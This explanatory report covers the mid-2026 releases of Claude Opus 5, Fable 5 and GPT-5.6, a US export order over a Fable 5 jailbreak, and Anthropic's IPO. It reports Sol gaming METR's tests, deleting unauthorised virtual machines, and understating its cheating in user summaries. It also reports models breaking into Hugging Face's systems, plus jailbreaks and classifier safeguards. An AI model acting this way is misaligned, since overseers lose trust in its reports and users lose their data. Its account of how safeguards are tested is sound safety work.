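# The Claude Opus 5 launch, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's stock market listing, June to December 2026

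## The companies, their models and how a US listing works

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its GPT-5.6 models generally available. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. These events are connected because Anthropic was gauging investors' interest the same summer it was competing with OpenAI for customers, and those customers' spending was much of what it had to offer investors.

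Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, called the month of the two launches the busiest yet for frontier models, which are those at or near the limit of what AI can do. Sankrityayan counted four major labs that released a flagship model or something close to one.

### Subscriptions, tokens and the cost of a task

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to large language models, programs that take in text and images and write text in reply. Anthropic's models are called Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004, so only Anthropic and OpenAI had a listing to plan.

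Customers pay by subscription or by usage. A subscription covers a limited amount of use in the company's own apps. When Opus 5 came out, Claude Pro cost $20 a month and Claude Max $100 to $200, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Businesses that want a model inside their own software use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word or part of a longer one, and the companies quote prices per million tokens. Sankrityayan lists Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's workhorse model of July, at $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written.

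Token prices also affect subscribers, though less visibly. When OpenAI cut the API prices of its two smaller models on 30 July, it kept subscription fees the same and made each use of those models count less against a subscriber's quota (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

An API bill has three main rates. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far, which the software normally resends at every turn. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including the reasoning before its answer, and cost five times the input rate on Opus 5 and six times on OpenAI's flagship. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored, and they are billed at a lower rate when reused. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) sets the charge for storing a passage at 1.25 times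 the normal input rate and for each reuse at a tenth of that rate, with storage for at least 30 minutes. A passage used twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal rate instead of twice. Caching saves the most for agents, which are models that work through a long job in many steps and process a growing history again at each one.

How many output tokens a request uses depends heavily on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. Opus 5 has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and uses high by default. The previous Opus model also had five, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, although the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented the ability to toggle between cost and capability as a feature of the new model. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* explains that the levels guide the model's reasoning without fixing its amount,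 so an easy question at a high setting may still get a short answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a similar setting that also includes "max", which gives the model more time to reason, run checks and revise its approach. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that at the next level up, "ultra", four agents work in parallel by default.

The price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a job will cost. A more useful figure is cost per task, the average cost of the tokens a model uses to attempt one test task. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it reasons at length. Output tokens from OpenAI's flagship cost more than those from Opus 5, but the flagship cost less per task when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran both at max effort. Two models with the same price per token can also differ greatly in cost per task. One early customer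 told Anthropic that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on a trading benchmark with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens, though Anthropic selected that testimonial for *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and most jobs probably won't show a gap that wide.

By the end of July both companies were advertising cost per task, a figure that applies only to one set of tasks at one effort setting. It measures cost per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds, so a model that fails often can look cheaper than it is to someone who needs the work finished. The figure can also be based on estimates. In a footnote to its preview, OpenAI explains that it simulated its API costs offline and warns that real results may vary substantially.

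### The model tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a ladder of models, and a customer chooses a rung by weighing ability against price and speed.

| Company | Tier | Role in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet | Cheaper model for coding and tool use, the one most teams would actually deploy |
| Anthropic | Opus | Everyday work that needs more ability; the default on Claude Max |
| Anthropic | Fable | Dearer flagship on general release |
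| Anthropic | Mythos | Restricted access; strongest in biology research and offensive cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | Sol | Flagship |
| OpenAI | Terra | Balanced model for everyday work |
| OpenAI | Luna | Fastest and cheapest |

Anthropic also has a smaller tier, Haiku, which had no fifth-generation model by the end of July. In both companies' model names, the number marks the generation and the word marks the tier. OpenAI introduced its three tier names with GPT-5.6 and said that each tier could advance at its own pace.

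The ladder is a guide to price and access more than a strict ranking of ability. Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5 but beat it on several of the tests Anthropic published. Mythos differs from the other models partly because it is more dangerous. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding security flaws in software but remained far behind at turning those flaws into working attacks.

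### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in comparisons of the summer's models.

The Intelligence Index, the broadest of these benchmarks, combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks into one score. It is run by Artificial Analysis, which is independent of the model developers. Frontier-Bench tests difficult technical work, mostly in software. In one task, a model receives a drawing of a machine part and has to write code that rebuilds the part in 3D. Anthropic ran version 0.1 of Frontier-Bench itself for the results in the Opus 5 announcement, with five attempts at each task. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs CursorBench to measure how well models write code inside its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it.

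*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test in which an agent plays unfamiliar games and is scored on how efficiently it works out their rules. The test has little to do with office work. The organisation ARC Prize runs it and verifies the scores, so an ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence than a developer's report on its own model.

Each of these scores applies to a model at a particular effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an ARC-AGI-3 result at high effort only, because the testers had too little time before the launch to run the other settings. Anthropic's safeguards can also affect these scores. When a safety classifier, a separate check for risky requests, flags something sent to Fable 5, an older model can answer instead, which is called fallback. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 with fallback on, and Anthropic ran Frontier-Bench with fallback on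 for both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Some of the answers behind those scores may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

### From confidential draft to first trade

A company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or qualify for an exemption before it can legally offer or sell shares in the United States. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a company usually files a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mostly of a prospectus describing the business, its finances and its risks for potential investors.

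The process normally starts in private. Since 2017, SEC staff have been willing to review a draft registration statement from a company of any size without publishing it, so the company can learn the regulator's objections before competitors and journalists see its accounts. JD Supra's *SEC to Review Draft Registration* points out that a company can sometimes withdraw a draft if markets stall, without the stigma of a failed offering. A draft also commits the company to little. According to staff guidance in the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), it needs no signature or fee and doesn't legally count as a filing. When it announced its own draft on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) accordingly described the step as giving it "the option to go public".

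While the SEC's staff read the draft, the company can ask large institutional investors whether they might be interested in a possible offering, which lawyers call "testing the waters". Congress first allowed this in 2012 for emerging growth companies, a category now limited to firms with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it needed Rule 163B, which the SEC (2019) created to extend the permission to all companies. The rule allows these conversations before or after a company files. They count as offers of shares, but the rule exempts them from the usual ban on early offers. Only institutions can take part, so small investors have to wait for the prospectus.

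SEC staff then comment on the company's disclosure, and the company revises it. The staff give no opinion on whether the shares are a good buy. Their comment letters become public no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so until mid-December at the earliest, nobody outside the process could see what the SEC had asked the company to change.

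A company that used the private route must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the presentations it gives to investors. This gives the public time to read the accounts before the selling begins. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* sets this condition, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the agency kept it when it loosened other parts of the procedure in 2025. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on 26 October, before it had set a price range or a number of shares, and opened its roadshow on 10 November, the earliest date the rule allowed.

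Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share with its roadshow (Anthropic, 2026). The roadshow presentation, which Anthropic also put online as a video in eleven chapters, covered products, research, computing power and the company's financial model, with three chapters on corporate customers. During a roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, record in an order book how many shares each interested client would buy and at what price. They use the order book to recommend a final price, and the company decides.

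The banks have conflicting interests in setting the price. Their fee is usually a percentage of the price, which favours a high one, but a lower price pleases the clients who buy the shares and makes it easier to sell all the shares. According to the SEC bulletin, if the shares jump on the first day, those clients gain and the company may have raised less than it could have. Anthropic settled on $83, above its range, and the shares still opened 34% higher, according to the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

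A first-day price is weak evidence of what a company is worth, though, because normally only the shares from the offering trade at first. Founders, employees and early investors have usually agreed not to sell for a time, typically 180 days. High demand for the small supply of shares can push the price up steeply, and it can fall when those agreements expire.

The SEC was considering looser reporting rules for listed companies in 2026. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley in June, described one proposal that would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, and another that would exempt all newly listed companies, even very large ones, from the full disclosure requirements for at least five years. Neither proposal was final.

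### Why companies go quiet

The ban on early offers shapes public statements more than any other rule, because regulators and courts read the word "offer" broadly. According to the SEC's *Quiet Period*, it can include any communication that might generate public interest in a company or its shares. Federal law doesn't define the quiet period, but in practice it runs at least from the filing of the registration statement until the SEC declares the statement effective. Breaking the restrictions is called gun-jumping, and even remarks about the growth of a company or its industry may qualify. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide, *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025), lists among the consequences strict liability for statements that nobody had properly vetted and a "cooling off" period imposed by the SEC. That delay could cause a company to miss favorable market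 conditions.

SEC rules protect the release of factual business information, so a company may still launch a product and publish its price. Rule 135 also lets it announce a planned offering in a limited notice. Anthropic's June announcement was such a notice, with two short paragraphs, no figures and no praise of the company. Rule 134 allows somewhat fuller notices, but only after a public filing.

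Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, after submitting its confidential draft and before filing publicly. A draft doesn't count as a filing, so the general ban on offers still applied, except for talks with institutions. The launch announcement covers test results, prices and safeguards and doesn't mention the share sale. Lawyers would have insisted on that omission whether or not anyone at the company chose the date with investors in mind, so it isn't evidence for or against a link between the launch and the listing.

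## June and early July 2026: government holds and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, eight days after announcing its confidential draft for a share sale. On 12 June the company switched the model off for every customer because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

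### The order against Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public model of this class.

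Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not bar American users, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Customers kept access to the other Claude models.

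The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and issued the order.

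Anthropic thought this far too little to justify a recall. It gave weaker models the same problems and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker only what a much cheaper model would have provided.

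These are Anthropic's own results, though, and its description of the incident changed between the two statements. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. It mentioned the exploit code only in its 30 June account.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies it as an "is informed" licence requirement under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules, which mostly rely on published criteria. With an "is informed" notice, the bureau instead tells one company directly that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce therefore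 demanded a licence and didn't ban the models, but Anthropic had no licence and had to comply that evening, so the distinction made no practical difference.

The rules also apply within the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an order under export law could apply to foreign staff in Anthropic's offices.

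Export controls are a doubtful fit for a chatbot. When someone abroad sends a prompt, the model stays on the provider's servers and only the reply is sent abroad. The Harvard Law Review essay treats as unsettled whether the provider has then exported anything, and the order makes sense only if it has. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka also found the use of export controls unusual, because governments have historically used them to keep hardware, weapons systems and sensitive technologies from foreign adversaries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described an escalation and advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to identify their users.

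A bipartisan group of politicians wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June asking him to explain the order's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site that hadn't confirmed the names of the signatories. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. He told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a licence was "no longer required" for exporting either model, including deemed exports. The withdrawal ended the dispute but left unresolved whether Commerce had the authority to impose the requirement.

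### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June and restored access the next day. Mythos 5 had returned slightly earlier for a set of US organisations, after the government approved this on 26 June. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

The main technical change was a new safety classifier. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to search for vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders both do that. Finally, they block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic had already made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only gets requests in the margin past the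 classifiers is of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 then notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and many customers had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. The change made Fable 5 more irritating for programmers and, going by Anthropic's account of the technique, hardly any safer, though it presumably helped get the order lifted.

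Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The failure of the old safeguards had prompted the department's order.

When its models came back online, Anthropic made several promises to the government. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. Anthropic doesn't describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome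 a fragile truce.

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could come across it

The Amazon technique would presumably score close to zero on the first, since Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, but it might score high on the third if a plain request to fix some code was enough. The industry had no such agreed scale in June, so the government had no shared standard for judging when a jailbreak was bad enough to act on.

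### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and they asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government about the partners' participation. The partners could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the models weren't yet in ChatGPT.

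OpenAI describes a request and does not mention a legal order. Congress had not agreed on a law that would have provided for one. The Great American AI Act, which would create the first federal framework for AI, was still a discussion draft, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka. The Trump administration had issued an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, but OpenAI wrote that it was still working with officials on a framework for implementing the order and a repeatable process for future releases.

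The government had just shown that it could require a licence for foreign users by letter, with immediate effect. A company that couldn't verify its users' nationality would then have to withdraw its model everywhere. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone threatened it with such a letter, and nobody would have needed to. Its consent was legally voluntary, but it consented while its main rival's flagship model was off the market.

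Accounts differ on how far the government's control went. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only those the White House had specifically approved could get access. OpenAI's wording is weaker. It said it had shared the partners' participation with officials, which could mean anything from a courtesy notice to a veto. OpenAI did not explain what the officials examined or concluded. Its published test results come from its own staff, the British government and private organisations, but not from any US agency.

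The best argument for holding the models back comes from OpenAI's own *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes several rounds of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked over long tasks such as developing exploits and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't get, including the exact wording of the safety policies and a live view of the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks before the launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

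After a general release, anyone who discovers such a jailbreak can use it, so some extra time with known partners is useful. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the government's request. Four private firms had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview began, and OpenAI could have extended that work without being asked.

OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent. It argued that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users", including the people who defend computer systems. According to OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at attacking well-protected targets. If so, a delay would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can keep using other models, including open-source ones. The argument depends on defenders keeping their advantage, which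 OpenAI itself warns may shrink as models get better at attacking.

Anthropic objected to the procedure. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for that reason would stop nearly all new releases.

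The handling of GPT-5.6 somewhat supports this complaint. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a narrow jailbreak, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though British testers expected to find more universal jailbreaks. It is hard to find one standard that explains both decisions. Fable 5 may have been the more dangerous model underneath, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's figures put its own flagship, Sol, close behind. Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

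### Prices, "max" and "ultra"

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began and at the same prices.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 58.9 | 80.0 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | 55.0 | 77.4 |
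| Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | 51.2 | 74.6 |

At these rates, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.60 on Sol, 80 cents on Terra and 32 cents on Luna, before any discount for cached input. From Sol to Luna, the scores fall much less steeply than the prices. The Coding Agent Index, another Artificial Analysis score, covers only programming. Terra is half the price of the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, and scored slightly higher on both indexes. OpenAI cut the Terra and Luna prices after three weeks, on 30 July.

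Access to the models depended on the user's plan. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan got Terra, while those on Plus and more expensive plans could choose any of the three models. In ordinary chat, the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans offered Sol at medium effort and above.

The "max" setting, which gives a single model the most time to reason, is above "xhigh" on the effort scale. Everyone with GPT-5.6 in Codex or ChatGPT Work could turn it on.

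"Ultra" runs four agents in parallel by default, which uses more tokens but finishes demanding jobs sooner. OpenAI offered ultra to Plus subscribers and above in Codex, but only to Pro and Enterprise customers in ChatGPT Work. Developers could build something similar with a trial feature of the API.

Ultra improved Sol's scores by only two or three percentage points, so the main reason to use it is the time it saves. Scores rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work; from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research; and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

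Another new feature, Programmatic Tool Calling, is designed to reduce the cost of long agent jobs. Normally, when a model uses a tool such as a database search, it receives the whole result as input, and the user pays for every token. With this feature, GPT-5.6 can write a small program that runs several tools, filters their results and returns only the relevant parts to the model.

OpenAI changed the family again in August, putting updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT while leaving Codex and ChatGPT Work on the July models. Since then, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred to two slightly different models. OpenAI gave the new versions the same risk ratings as the July ones.

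### OpenAI's performance claims

OpenAI's launch claims were mostly about efficiency, and it used Fable 5 as its main comparison. On the Intelligence Index, Sol at max effort scored 58.9 against Fable 5's 59.9, while taking 61% less time and costing about half as much. On the Coding Agent Index, it beat Fable 5 by 2.8 points while using less than half the output tokens and costing about a third less.

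On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks from 55 fields, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 13.1 points higher than Fable 5. At medium effort, Sol still led by 11.4 points at about a quarter of Fable 5's cost. Terra and Luna also scored higher than Fable 5, at around a sixteenth of its cost. These costs are again OpenAI's estimates.

However, the older GPT-5.5 had already scored 46.9 on this test, compared with Fable 5's 40.5, so OpenAI had much of Sol's lead before GPT-5.6. The announcement's text gives Sol a score of 53.6, but its results table gives 52.7, so the gain over GPT-5.5 was either 6.7 or 5.8 points.

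Similarly, OpenAI credits Sol with the BrowseComp record in its text, but the table shows that Sol reached it only with the ultra setting.

The table also includes results less favorable to Sol, which the announcement's text does not mention. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Sol scored 64.6% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Fable 5 was also slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, which rates professional work. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genomics test because the safeguards on Anthropic's model cause it to refuse most of the questions.

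Sol's progress is easier to see when it is compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Sol scored 62.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, Sol scored 7.78%, about 18 times GPT-5.5's 0.43% but still very low.

### Why OpenAI rated the models below "Critical"

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose two highest grades are High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and below Critical in both. It had never before given a High rating to the smaller models in a family.

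In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests for the High grade, and the new models exceeded its warning level on three. On one set of virology questions, for example, Sol got 55.5% right, while human virologists had averaged 22.1%.

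OpenAI used three tests of protein and DNA design to assess Sol for the Critical grade, and Sol scored below the warning level on all of them. On the first, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, Sol scored 0.529, practically the same as GPT-5.5, against a warning level of 0.600. OpenAI set the warning levels by judgement, with advice from experts, and calls the 0.600 preliminary.

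In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. To test for this, OpenAI gave Sol large amounts of computing time to look for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. Sol kept up research campaigns for days and developed some credible leads into components of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI thinks this was because Sol didn't judge well enough which leads were worth pursuing.

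That is decent evidence for the rating, but it comes from failed attempts, and a better set-up might succeed. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that its evaluations give a lower bound on what the models can do.

OpenAI therefore relied heavily on safeguards. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. In Sol and Terra, it also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a second check determines whether to block it. A separate reasoning model reviews conversations that simpler classifiers flag, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep making dangerous requests.

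OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. They will also block some legitimate activity, so users in ChatGPT and Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology material and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity material. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially got through all the defences on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none of them after further work. That result applies to only one attack, and the UK testers kept finding others.

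### What outside testers found

The outside results on cyberattacks broadly fit OpenAI's rating. UK AISI ran Sol ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it seven times, while GPT-5.5 had completed it twice. The institute judged Sol capable of attacking at least small, weakly defended company networks if it already has access and someone directs it to attack. It also noted that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulation.

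Irregular, a security company, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of them, or just under 10%, and none at the hardest level. GPT-5.5 had solved about 5% of a very similar set. Irregular described Sol as level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, a more modest verdict than the British results suggest.

The nonprofit SecureBio tested Sol with the biology filters off, along with a version stripped of safeguards. On several expert-level tests, one of the two got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded, but progress on longer practical tasks was small. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's judgement and communication were still limited.

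METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI can complete by itself. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR could not pin down Sol's score because the model cheated so much. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

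If METR counts the cheating as failure, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts the cheating as success, the time horizon is above 270 hours, far outside the range the tests can measure. Excluding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research.

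OpenAI suspects that the cheating is a side effect of training the model to follow instructions and keep going. Its own test results are consistent with this. In simulated coding work inside the company, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although it rarely did so. In one real incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model on long coding jobs.

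The finding isn't uniform. UK AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's cybersecurity runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. But it also found that Sol often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. A company that reads only the summaries could easily miss the cheating.

METR took some comfort from this openness, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour, it would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

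Scores collected in the days after general release were strong but uneven. On 11 July The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Sol second of 38 models on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, with 82.9% on 41 private problems. Sol ranked first of 55 on chess puzzles, fourth of 28 on CursorBench, and 59th of 158 on a test of how often a model detects nonsense.

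Later in the summer OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. During internal security tests in July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and that nobody had intended either model to do it.

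## July 2026: Google's late Gemini 3.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3

By 9 July 2026 Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 on general release. Google had promised its new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but still hadn't released it when Opus 5 came out on 24 July. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, which came close to the American flagships and cost much less per task than Fable 5.

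### A flagship promised for June

Google builds its Flash models for speed and low cost and its larger Pro models for ability. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference, where chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the Pro version would follow the next month. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) quotes a Google blog post from the same day saying that the company's staff were already using 3.5 Pro. The newest Pro model available to customers was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview from February.

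According to *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a guide on the website FindSkill, prediction markets in mid-June implied a 50 to 55% chance that Google would release the model by the end of the month. A few corporate customers were already testing it.

Business Insider soon reported that Google was now aiming to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in July. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) summarised that report on 25 June in *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). According to Business Insider's source, Google wanted more examples of real business use from its early testers and time to adjust the model. Google had also been dealing with complaints that 3.5 Flash used up tokens too quickly.

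### Bloomberg's report of 16 July

Three weeks later Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, mainly because Google was still trying to improve the model's coding. The model was only about two weeks late by Pichai's public promise, but many people outside Google had expected it at the May conference, and Bloomberg's sources were presumably measuring the delay against an internal plan.

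A second Ifeng article, *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), relays more of Bloomberg's account. Ten current and former employees described frustration among engineers, researchers and managers, many of whom feared that Google would lose ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. In late June Google had changed Gemini's training data to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Google was therefore reworking the model's training at about the time Business Insider's source was talking about testers' feedback.

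Bloomberg's sources also blamed how Google is organised. Many groups inside the company have a say before a model is released, and each new model has to be fitted into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Rival factions were building their own AI coding tools. These problems might explain why Google is slow in general, but it released Flash models on time despite them, and the coding results explain why 3.5 Pro was late.

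Google was also discussing 3.5 Pro's abilities and industry safety standards with the US government. Nothing in the reported account suggests that officials asked Google to wait, as they had asked OpenAI to do in June. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "productively engaged" with the government on model testing, and that it was testing 3.5 Pro and an upgraded Flash model with partners. The spokesperson responded to criticism that Google was slow by saying, "We're shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

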